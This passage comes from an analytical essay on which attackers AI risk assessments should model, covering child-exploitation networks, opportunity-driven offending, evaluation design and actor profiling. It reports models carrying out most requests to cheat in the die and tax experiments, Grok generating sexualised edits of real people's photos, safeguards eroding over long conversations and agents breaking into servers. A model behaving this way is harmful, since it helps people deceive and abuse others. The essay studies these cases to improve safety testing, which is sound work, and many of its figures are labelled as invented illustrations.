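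That decision is difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million teenagers use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and 9,999 other teenagers. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be planning violence. A developer that reported them all to the police would alarm thousands of families, including those of children who write horror stories, while a developer that reported none would leave the police unaware of all 90 planners. Trained people would have to review the flagged conversations before anyone called the police.

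### Is nihilistic violent extremism a real category?

Clifford (2026), a threat analyst at Recorded Future, argues in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing* that the authorities should drop the label. In Clifford's view, the FBI has grouped unlike people together because they use the same online spaces. Nihilists believe that nothing has a purpose, but the US government itself defines extremists as people who use violence for political or social goals. Some groups under the label are neo-Nazi and want society to collapse so that white supremacists can rebuild it. Most studies of 764, by contrast, find that its members mainly want status, sexual gratification or violence for its own sake.

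Clifford's argument about motives is much stronger than the point about the word "nihilistic", which the FBI could address by choosing a better name. In its own warning, the FBI described motives as "highly individualized" and acknowledged that some offenders may want only status, belonging or sexual gratification. Those offenders don't meet the bureau's definition of nihilistic violent extremists.

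Clifford also thinks the label does harm. It diverts counterterrorism analysts from other threats, and it may make 764 more attractive to people who want notoriety. He has seen members boast that the government ranks them with the Islamic State. In *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, the journalist Klippenstein asks whether it makes sense to call crimes terrorism when minors commit many of them and some of those minors were victims first.

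The agencies have not answered Clifford directly, but their officials have explained how they use the term. On the FBI's podcast, one agent applied it only to people who want to "bring down the fabric of society", not to those who exploit children for other reasons. He said the bureau handles these cases like any other violent crime or child exploitation case. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *The Frightening Reality of Online Predators* also acknowledged mixed motives, but treated "764" and NVE as names for the same networks.

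That partly answers the objection about motives, but officials don't apply the distinction consistently. The claim that these are ordinary criminal cases is also hard to reconcile with *How the DOJ is Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism as Domestic Terrorism*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

Other specialists see some value in the category. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* calls it a valuable step forward for American counterterrorism. However, its opening example is a 17-year-old who allegedly killed his parents to help start a revolution and "save the white race", which is plainly a cause. Another Just Security article accepts that the threat is real and praises the action against 764, but argues that the label is flawed.

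Argentino proposes a narrower definition that covers people who encourage or commit serious violence for its own sake, with no clear end state. This removes the contradiction Clifford identified. The definition is still hard to apply, because Argentino lists nine drivers, from sadism to trauma, and hasn't worked out how many must be present or how much each should count.

For an AI threat model, it seems better to write two profiles and leave the "nihilistic" label to prosecutors. One profile would cover a person who coerces children for status or gratification, and the other a person who plans a physical attack mainly for notoriety. Neo-Nazi groups with a political aim would stay in the ideological terrorist category. The same person can fit both profiles at different times, but the profiles require different tests.

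### Which abilities matter to these actors

A person who coerces children needs their trust, which takes time and attention. An FBI agent said investigators had identified offenders with five, ten or 20 victims each. A model that could sustain warm, consistent conversations for an offender might raise the number of victims without providing any dangerous technical knowledge. The ability to imitate a particular person or generate realistic images could have a similar effect.

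A would-be attacker's friends may object to violent talk or tell somebody about it, while a chatbot companion that tends to agree may encourage it. Other members of a violent network can encourage it too, so developers shouldn't assume that the chatbot is the main influence. Knowledge of weapons still matters for attackers, so developers should keep testing whether chatbots provide it.

Almost all of this harm falls below severity thresholds. Argentino's 194 cases include 14 deaths among victims and 2,776 people injured through sadistic sexual exploitation or coerced self-harm, numbers Argentino calls a gross underestimate. These deaths and injuries are spread over many incidents, but the threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires more than 50 people to be killed or seriously injured in a single incident.

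### Testing conversations that last for months

Most misuse tests send a model one request or a short exchange. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model encourages a troubled user in one reply out of 500. A test of 20 replies would have a 4% chance of finding the problem, while a user who received 1,500 replies over several months would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one such reply. This assumes that every reply carries the same risk, but a model responds to what came before, so the risk may rise as violent talk becomes normal in the conversation. A short test can't detect that rise.

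Evaluators could simulate users over hundreds of exchanges, with gaps of days and the model's memory switched on. Some simulated users would gradually become more interested in violence, and others would try to use the model to deceive someone who appears to be a child. At several points, the evaluators would repeat the simulated user's request in a new conversation. If the model refused more often in the new conversations than in the long ones, the difference would measure how much the history had weakened the safeguard.

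Child-safety specialists would need to write these scenarios and help judge the answers. A weapons expert may not recognise the early signs of grooming, or realise that a child who mentions a frightening online "friend" is asking for help. Some scenarios should have a victim as the user. Otherwise, a model that ends every conversation about abuse might score well on refusals while failing to help a child who has told nobody else.

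Image generators are also harder to test, because in many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children even to check a safeguard. Evaluators may have to measure whether a system blocks the request before it produces anything, or work with an organisation that has legal authority to test further. They should also test modified open-weight models, since offenders can run them without the developer's filters.

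## People whose harmful intent follows easy access

For some people, the ease of a harmful act helps cause the intent to commit it. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate may have had no such plan an hour earlier, whereas members of the online network 764 look for children to hurt, and many would carry on if an AI system refused to help them. Because easy access can create intent, the number of attackers depends on the capability being assessed, and a list of attackers drawn up before a model's release will be too short.

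A person belongs to this type if they would have dropped the idea had the act been harder. Suppose the fake image had taken a day's work instead of a minute. A pupil who would have lost interest belongs to this type, whether the wish to humiliate the classmate was months old or began with an advertisement for the app. A pupil who would have spent the day on it anyway is a committed attacker with a convenient tool. In the four-factor notation, the tool raises N, the number of people who want to act, as well as their chance of success.

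### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced routine activity theory in 1979 to explain crimes such as burglary. The theory holds that a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place, without a capable guardian. The guardian is usually an ordinary person, such as a neighbour, whose presence deters the offender. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) uses the theory to explain why burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, when electronic goods became lighter and more homes stood empty during the day. The weight of the smallest television on sale was the best predictor of a year's burglary rate.

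Routine activity theory takes the offender as given, so it explains how crime can rise without any more offenders. Felson and Clarke argue that easy opportunities also draw people into crime. In their example, poor security in a shop leads more people to try shoplifting and lets each of them steal more efficiently. Tests of uplift usually measure only the second effect.

Felson and Clarke also cite experiments from the 1920s in which American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. These results are evidence against a fixed division between people who offend and people who don't, at least for minor offences.

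### Suicide after Britain changed its gas

There is also evidence from suicide, a much graver act that people usually attribute to deep and lasting despair. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) studied suicides in England and Wales as carbon monoxide disappeared from the public gas supply. Gas accounted for about 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Total annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over the same period, while they rose in most other European countries.

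If everyone had switched methods, total suicides would have stayed about the same. In the yearly figures in Felson and Clarke's report, suicides by gas fell by 2,345 between 1963 and 1975, while suicides by all other methods rose by 324, or about 14% of that fall. The result depends heavily on the years chosen. In *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester compares 1958 with 1977 and finds that suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, nearly half of the fall in suicides by gas. Some of that rise may have had causes other than switching, and total suicides still fell by a quarter. Lester also found signs of switching in the Netherlands but not in Scotland.

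Clarke and Mayhew argued that if opportunity can determine whether an act as deeply motivated as suicide happens at all, the same is probably true of crime, where motives are usually weaker. The inference is reasonable, but their study shows that access affects whether people act, not that it creates the wish to act. Many of the people who would have died with easier access may already have been in despair. The difference matters little for forecasting harm, because people do damage only when they act on the wish.

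### Do people simply go elsewhere?

The usual objection is that prevention only moves crime to another place, time, target or method, which criminologists call displacement. Clarke, looking back on this research, explains that the objection is important because removing opportunities should reduce total crime if opportunity helps to cause it, but will only displace crime if opportunity just determines when and where people offend.

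Most of the evidence favours Clarke. Felson and Clarke cite a Dutch review of 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement and none found that displacement cancelled out the whole gain. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime nearby, in 27%. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found displacement to be uncommon.

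A small obstacle can prevent many thefts. In 1980, Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief had to bring one or risk attracting attention. According to Felson and Clarke's figures, motorcycle thefts had fallen from about 153,000 a year to 54,000 by 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts ended below their 1980 level.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Bogotá. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. The results suggest that the two policies together cut total crime by no more than 2–3%, though there were signs that homicide and rape fell by 5% across the city. One explanation the paper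 offers is that crimes with a sustained motive move elsewhere, while crimes of passion don't.

The Bogotá example may be a better guide to AI misuse than the motorcycle example. A patrol makes one street riskier to rob but leaves the next street as easy to rob as before. Similarly, when one image editor refuses a request, the user may quickly find another that accepts it. A single developer's refusal will therefore deter casual users only if finding an alternative takes noticeably more effort, and even then some will switch.

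### Lying through a machine

A tool can also make people feel less guilty about an act. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a game in which people could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and the biggest possible lie earned 60.

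In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
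| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result as writing the rule "report a six when the die shows a two", but the person doesn't have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating feel less wrong. They assigned people to the two methods at random, so the method itself must have caused the differences in honesty.

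The 15% figure needs some care because the researchers counted only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings as honest, so a person who set it at random would have looked honest just 14% of the time. The main findings also held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls, so the counting rule is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

A second study of 801 people made delegation optional. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so whichever method they had. Honesty among those who delegated was close to the first study's levels. Vague controls therefore changed what people asked the machine to do once they delegated, but didn't attract more people to it. This leaves a gap in the evidence for this actor type, because a threat model also has to estimate how many people will use the tool.

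Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant and for a language model. By the writers' own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of assistant. The assistants differed much more in how often they complied. Across this die game and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A human accomplice who refuses is a guardian of the kind Cohen and Felson described, and that guardian is lost when a compliant model takes the person's place.

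The participants were Americans recruited online, who could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice. The machines in the first two studies were simple programs, and the language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked better than general reminders about honesty. These experiments are good evidence that a tool's design can change how many people ask for petty dishonesty, but they can't show how many would ask for something violent.

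### Nudify apps

Nudify apps turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), from the child-protection organisation Thorn, reports a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, in which 2% said they had made such an image of somebody else. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,314 teenagers a year later, in which 8% said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls).

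Thorn asked only about images of other people, while the later survey also counted images of fictional characters or of the teenagers themselves, so these figures don't establish a fourfold rise in a year. The Jerusalem Post reported that 55.3% of 557 American teenagers in a third survey had made at least one nudified image. However, George Mason University's *Prevalence of Generative AI Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents*, the research team's own summary, describes this as teenagers using the tools on themselves, so it isn't a rate of harming others. In the same survey, 36% said somebody had made an image of them without their consent. Even allowing for the different questions, 8% and 55% are hard to reconcile, and the true rate remains uncertain.

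The reasons young people give are more informative about intent. One 14-year-old boy told Thorn that he wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, so his motive came before the tool. An 18-year-old said she had done it "because I was dared to". A dare like that works best when the task takes a few minutes, so she better illustrates intent that follows access. But only 24 people in Thorn's survey admitted making an image of someone else, too few to estimate how common each motive is. They found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. A 17-year-old boy quoted by Common Sense Media said there were "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over".

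Teenagers humiliated one another long before these apps existed, and Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* describes AI as a more powerful tool for that old impulse. This is surely true of some pupils. But earlier photo manipulation took time and skill, as Thorn notes, and many people don't act on an impulse if doing so takes an evening. None of the surveys included a question about what the pupils would have done without an app, so they can't show how many belong to this type.

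### Grok's image edits and a Japanese phone fraud

In January 2026, people on X used Grok to produce a wave of sexualised edits of others' photos. Nudify apps already existed, but a user had to find one and upload a picture. X put the photo, the chatbot and an audience in one place, and a user could ask for an edit by replying to somebody's post. Other users could see the request and copy it. X later limited the feature to paying subscribers and then restricted edits of real people.

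The wave fits the theory well because a small reduction in effort came before a large amount of abuse. It is weaker evidence about how many new people took part, because one person can make hundreds of abusive images and some of the users may have moved from other apps. To separate these effects, X would have to report how many accounts requested such images before and after each restriction, and how many of those accounts had never done so before. By contrast, the people who competed to get past image filters in 2024 enjoyed the obstacles that would put off a casual user.

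Japanese police arrested three teenage boys in 2025 over a fraud against a mobile phone company. The boys had allegedly used ChatGPT to help build a program that opened phone contracts through other people's accounts, and then sold the contracts. They also needed stolen login details and buyers, and had to keep working after the first attempt. This suggests a settled aim, so the case fits the low-skill operator better than the person whose intent follows easy access. Easy programming may still have made the fraud seem worth trying, but the arrest doesn't establish whether the boys would have given up without ChatGPT's help.

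### Two hundred incidents missing from the list

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 committed attackers each have a 20% chance of success and cause 200 incidents. A new tool then reaches 10 million people and leads one in 10,000 of them to try the same thing. That adds 1,000 attackers and, if they succeed equally often, another 200 incidents.

An assessor with a fixed list of attackers would miss all 200 incidents caused by people who formed harmful intent only after getting easy access to the tool. If the tool also raised the committed attackers' success rate from 20% to 25%, an uplift test would detect the 50 extra incidents from that increase but not the other 200.

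The assumption of equal success probably overstates the harm from newcomers, because someone acting on a whim is likely to have less skill and patience than a committed attacker. At a 2% success rate, the newcomers would cause only 20 incidents. The two groups' success rates are closer when the tool does nearly all the work, as a nudify app does. The one-in-10,000 figure is the hardest to replace with a measured one.

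### Harm that takes months

It is much less clear that easy access creates intent for serious crimes that take sustained effort. Each step gives a person another chance to get bored, frightened or ashamed. For illustration, someone acting on a whim might have an 80% chance of continuing after each step, while a committed attacker might have a 99% chance.

| Steps | People left out of 1,000 acting on a whim | People left out of 1,000 committed attackers |
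|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 990 |
| 5 | 328 | 951 |
| 30 | 1 | 740 |

Given these numbers, an assessor could ignore people acting on impulse for a thirty-step project but not for a five-step one. A biology project is still far from short. Few novices in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks in eight weeks, and an impulse is unlikely to last that long.

The gas study doesn't overturn this conclusion. It concerns suicide, a grave act that had become easy because most homes already had domestic gas, so it gives no evidence about people who must work for months towards killing strangers. Felson and Clarke may be right that opportunity plays a part in even the most carefully planned murders, but it can help a murderer who already has a motive without creating that motive.

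Righetti's argument does apply to long projects, because people are more likely to start one if they expect it to be quicker and to succeed. Even a tiny effect could matter. If a tool had a billion users and one in ten million formed a serious intention because of it, that would be 100 people. There is no evidence for such a rate, and moral revulsion probably keeps most people from considering mass murder however easy it becomes. It therefore seems right to treat easy access as a major cause of intent for quick, easy harms like fake images, and as a possible cause, worth monitoring, for catastrophic ones.

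AI agents could move some crimes from one group to the other. If an agent carries out 25 of 30 steps by itself, the person has only five chances to reconsider. This is already plausible for some cyberattacks, where a few words can start hours of work. A vague command also lets the user avoid describing the harm in detail, much as the dial did in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues.

### Measuring effort and testing small obstacles

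For these actors, assessors need to know how much effort a harmful result takes. They could record the time, money, decisions and switches between websites it takes to get from the first idea to the result, both with the new model and with existing tools. A model that adds no new ability could still cut the time from twenty minutes to one. A model's expert knowledge matters less here than its ability to interpret vague requests and its availability in apps people already use.

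Felson and Clarke's account of fake coins that passengers used in London Underground ticket machines gives a rough idea of how strongly effort can affect the number of offences. Any schoolchild could make the fake 50p coin, and staff found nearly 95,000 a month at the peak. The fake pound coin required metalworking skill and equipment, and staff never found as many as 3,500 a month. The difference reflects skill as well as effort, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is large enough to justify measuring both.

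Small obstacles also become worth testing as safeguards. A developer could make users wait before an image edit, confirm that they have the subject's consent, or state plainly what they want an agent to do. The last of these would remove some of the vagueness that made cheating comfortable. None of them would stop a determined attacker, so professional red-teamers testing them would probably rate them as nearly useless.

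If one such step deterred 90% of the newcomers and 5% of the committed attackers in the invented example, the newcomers would cause 20 incidents and the committed attackers 190, so the total would fall from 400 to 210. A test limited to committed attackers would show a reduction of only 5%.

Obstacles slow down everyone else too. A ten-second delay for 10 million people takes up about 28,000 hours, or nearly 150 hours for each of the 190 incidents it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. If the developer could limit the delay to the 1% of users who edit photos of real people, and still catch the same newcomers, the time lost would fall to about an hour and a half per incident.

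Evaluators could measure the effect with a harmless temptation like the die game. They would give participants a tool that could cheat for them, randomly assign whether using it took one step, five steps or a short wait, and record how many people started and how many finished. Some participants would also have a second tool without the obstacle, either one click or several minutes away. This would measure displacement directly, whereas a developer using only its own records would count everyone who left for a competitor as a success. The evaluators should repeat the test with the same people after a few weeks, because an obstacle that makes people hesitate the first time may soon stop making them think.

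## Ways to widen the list of actors in an assessment

A ten-second delay that deters a casual user won't stop an insider, and a test of junior engineers gives no information about resellers. But a developer that ran a separate test for every kind of attacker would struggle to release a model. To cover more attackers, assessors could add named profiles to the ones they already use, describe each attacker by attributes such as skill, access and intent, or leave attackers out and measure only what the model can do.

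### Adding named profiles

The simplest change is to list more types of attacker, such as an employee of a cloud host or a beginner who directs an agent. Specific attackers are easier to picture, so a red-teamer told to act like a careless reseller knows roughly what to try, and a board member can see why the test is worth paying for. The developer can also keep its existing thresholds and add to them.

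An attacker profile is most useful when it is specific. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, compared how twelve developers' frameworks described attackers in April 2026. Magic, a small AI company, gave one of the fullest descriptions. Its attacker is a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could turn that into a test with little guesswork. At least three of the twelve (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) described no attacker for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

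*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, analyses each risk by deployment environment and enabling capability as well as threat source. For cyberattacks, the threat sources are attackers who use AI agents to reach more victims cheaply, highly skilled attackers who use them against hardened targets, and well-resourced organisations such as state-sponsored groups. The environments include anonymous criminal servers, a botnet with more than 50 nodes and a state's clandestine facility. The laboratory uses these combinations to derive "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for scenarios that could lead to them.

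This scheme makes assessors consider an attacker's resources. A model that adds little for someone with a laptop may add a lot for someone who also has a botnet and a collection of undisclosed software flaws.

The laboratory used the scheme less in its tests than in its analysis. In one set of exercises, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden string. The stated threat source was a "semi-knowledgeable" person working with an agent, but the agent worked alone, so the score would have been the same if the laboratory had named a beginner or a state hacker instead. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expanded the tests of autonomous attacks to 32 environments. It still included no human participant when measuring "uplift", which it defines as collaboration between a human and an AI system. Leaving people out makes sense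 in a test of autonomy, but such a test is a weak measure of how much a model helps a person.

The scheme's labels can also exclude actors. The project's web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists the threat source for misuse as "External malicious actors", which, read literally, leaves out a developer's own staff.

Each new profile costs money because it needs a test, a baseline and people who understand that kind of attacker. Real attackers also combine profiles. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters was a gang that grew out of a loose collective and offered to pay insiders, so separate tests of gangs, collectives and insiders could all miss what they achieve together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that a taxonomy of risks can seem misleadingly complete when there is little data behind it.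 A long list of attackers can mislead in the same way, since readers may assume it includes every type.

### Describing attackers by attributes

Zhang proposes to describe every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels.

| Attribute | Levels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI systems | 5 | Writes prompts in ordinary interfaces | Extends what the field thought possible |
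| Knowledge of the weapon or attack | 5 | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | 5 | One to four people who do everything | 100 or more people with institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Money | 5 | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | 5 | Under a day | Over six months |

A profile consists of one level from each row. This suits attackers with uneven strengths, whom a single scale would have to place at one overall level. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time.

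The levels can also determine how an evaluator sets up a test. For example, evaluators must choose whether a model gets five attempts at a task or a hundred, and Zhang points out that the right number depends on the attacker's time and money. Filling in the profile before testing also prevents evaluators from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers publish their trial analysis plans in advance for a similar reason.

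*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also starts from what the attacker already has. It describes harm as a gate and the attacker's resources as a ladder leading up to it. Some rungs, such as money, materials, staff or an audience, are already in place. AI can add others, and the remaining gap is the actor's distance to harm. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

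CSIS uses a recent biology experiment to show that the same capability can leave some actors much further than others from being able to cause harm. Researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 that worked. The work took experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. A beginner with the same models would still lack most of the requirements, whereas a well-equipped laboratory might lack only one or two.

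CSIS recommends that evaluators record six things: the harmful outcome; what the actor already has; the bottleneck that the model weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human work and physical obstacles that remain; and whether the same capability helps defenders. Evaluators could do this for an insider or a reseller as easily as for a novice. But CSIS lists novices, experts, organisations and states as the actors to test, which is close to the usual ladder of actor types. Its method also covers one actor at a time, so it doesn't show how many such actors there are.

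The main drawback of using attributes is the number of combinations. Zhang's table allows 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, which would take an evaluator about 240 years to test at one a week. The table also has no row for intent or for how much a person directs an agent, and it covers access to the model only indirectly. Adding three kinds of intent, four degrees of human direction and four routes to the model would raise the total to 600,000 for just one type of harm and one version of the model.

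Many of these profiles are absurd, such as a hundred-person institution with less than $1,000. A method from software testing reduces the number further by requiring only that every pair of levels from different attributes appears together in at least one profile. For Zhang's six attributes, 25 well-chosen profiles are enough. But those 25 include at most a fifth of the possible combinations of any three five-level attributes, and the threat from some of the most worrying actors depends on three attributes at once. One example is an employee with a valid login, little skill and an agent that needs no supervision.

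Attributes can therefore fail even when an assessor fills in every row. They describe a huge number of possible attackers without indicating which ones exist, so the assessor still has to choose and may pick those that are easiest to test. A row of six codes is also much harder to picture than a named person. Attributes seem more useful for checking a list of profiles than for replacing it. For example, they can show an assessor that every profile on the list has the same route to the model, which means the list leaves out actors who use other routes.

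### Measuring capability alone

The best argument for leaving attackers out of an assessment is that assessors are bad at predicting them. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an evaluator who measured only whether a model could break into servers would have had reason to worry, but one who worked from a list of human attackers might not have. Capability tests are also easy to repeat, since a computer can run most of them on each new model.

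*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) presents the view that tracking capabilities broadly provides early warning, because a change in technology or circumstances can suddenly make an unused capability practical. The paper mostly opposes this view. It acknowledges that risk frameworks, including its own, are incomplete, but argues that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities, which requires studying how attackers adopt new tools.

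An attacker might adopt an AI tool because it cuts costs, reaches more victims, requires little expertise, or gets past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability with less effect than expected was writing fraudulent emails. Language models could already write convincing ones, but the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell suddenly that year when a provider of free web domains shut down. This suggested to them that writing the email had never been what limited phishing. They also cite an older argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If that is right, tests of how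 convincingly a model writes emails measure the wrong skill.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested three 2024 chatbots on 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them without refusing, and were correct between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques only a little and were useful mainly to people who already had some technical knowledge. Someone who looked only at the refusal rate might have thought the risk was higher.

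That verdict is now out of date, but their reasoning has proved sound. They warned that the risk would rise if tools automated the work, cut labour costs and became easy to obtain. By October 2026, one hacker's agents were breaking into company websites for about $50 each. The example also shows that relying on evidence of adoption is dangerous, because attackers may take a year or two to start using a capability and then adopt it quickly, and a developer that waited for that evidence would already have released the model.

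Measuring capability alone doesn't show what to do next. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape, which makes it harder to justify particular safeguards. Evaluators also can't fully avoid assumptions about attackers. Giving a model five attempts and $20 of computing implies an attacker with little patience or money, even if the evaluator never says so. The approach fails when nobody notices these assumptions and readers take a low score for that attacker to apply to all attackers.

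### Company networks and three kinds of attacker

A worked example shows what a capability score leaves out. Suppose a new agent can break into the network of a company with reasonably up-to-date software but no dedicated security team. The table uses invented numbers to compare the expected harm from three kinds of attacker before and after the agent's release. The four factors are the number of attackers (N), access (A), success (S) and harm (H). H covers a successful attacker's whole year of activity, so it rises if the agent lets one person attack more companies.

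| Attacker | N | A | S | H | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill operators, before | 4,000 | 50% | 0.5% | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Low-skill operators, after | 8,000 | 50% | 10% | $400,000 | $160 million |
| Disloyal employees of the target, before | 200 | 50% | 30% | $1 million | $30 million |
| Disloyal employees of the target, after | 200 | 50% | 45% | $1 million | $45 million |
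| State teams, before | 20 | 100% | 80% | $5 million | $80 million |
| State teams, after | 20 | 100% | 90% | $5 million | $90 million |

Low-skill operators go from last place to first because their chance of success rises twentyfold, their number doubles as news of the easier attacks spreads, and each successful operator does twice as much damage. State teams gain the least. The employees also gain less than low-skill operators because they can already log in, although the agent helps them reach machines they are not supposed to use.

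A better model can raise an actor's chance of success, S, by a factor of at most 1/S, because S can't exceed 100%. That limit is 1.25 for the state teams and 200 for the low-skill operators. A capability that makes a task easy will therefore tend to change the position of people who usually fail at it. State teams and employees keep their order because both already succeeded fairly often.

The new ranking depends heavily on access. If account checks cut A from 50% to 10% for the operators and the employees, their expected harm falls to $32 million and $9 million, and state teams return to first place. State teams could run an open-weight model on their own machines, so their A stays at 100%. Operators and state teams have equal expected harm when the operators' A is about 28%. A developer deciding which of the two to worry about more would learn more from measuring how well its account checks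 work than from testing the agent again.

The order doesn't change for an assessor who counts only very large incidents. Suppose damage exceeds $100 million in one of every 50 successful attacks by state teams, one in 500 by employees and one in 10,000 by low-skill operators. After the release, the expected number of such incidents is 0.36 a year from state teams, 0.09 from employees and 0.04 from low-skill operators. Before the release, the figures were 0.32, 0.06 and 0.001 respectively. So two assessors could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which attacker matters most, if one adds up all harm and the other counts only very large incidents.

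A capability test would have given one figure, perhaps that the agent gets into 10% of test networks. Nobody could have worked out the rest of the table from that figure, but it could have been the first sign that the table needed updating. Developers could therefore run capability tests on every model, use attributes to look for gaps, and keep named profiles for the few attackers that justify an expensive test.

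### Choosing actors when base rates are poor

Assessors rarely know how many attackers of a given type exist. They can start with incident reports, but these overrepresent attackers who get caught, such as operators who left their logs or control panels open. Ziosi and colleagues add that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may favour events that attract publicity over the most likely or most severe ones.

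This bias can hide an entire type of attacker. Suppose there are 200 careless attackers and 200 careful ones, and investigators catch 20% of the careless and 1% of the careful. Their files will contain 40 careless attackers and two careful ones, so careful attackers will seem rare even though they are just as common.

With two separate sources, an assessor can estimate how many operators neither has found. Suppose a developer bans 60 operators, security companies identify 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer caught 12 of the security companies' 40, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all operators, there are about 200 (60 ÷ 0.3). The two lists name 88 different operators, so about 112 are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low if careless operators are more likely to appear on both lists, as they probably are here, so an assessor should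 treat it as a minimum.

Incidents also can't reveal an attacker who hasn't appeared yet, and developers' frameworks are supposed to prepare for risks that have not yet emerged, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Experts can fill some of the gap, though the number of attackers is among the hardest things for them to estimate. Murray and colleagues' ransomware study found that nine specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. One specialist apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower. Only some of the specialists furthest from the group's average reported suitably wide ranges of uncertainty.

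It may help to ask experts whether a group is large enough to change the ranking, which is easier than estimating its size. In the example above, there would have to be about 711 employees, instead of 200, to cause as much expected harm as the low-skill operators. A specialist who can't choose between 150 and 300 may still be confident that 711 is too many, in which case assessors can rank the two groups without a precise estimate.

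To decide which attackers to leave out, Murray and colleagues dropped unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. These rules are sensible for a first study, but favouring common attacks makes new types of attacker more likely to be left out. OpenAI's "net new" criterion leaves more room for them, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company's framework for having no pre-release procedure for finding new areas of risk or changes in known ones.

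A better rule would be to add an actor only if the new profile changes something the developer does. Insiders meet this rule because the safeguards against them differ from those against customers. Two kinds of criminal gang can share a profile if the developer would use the same test and safeguards for both. The actor's plausibility should also rest on a real case or a test result, not on imagination alone.

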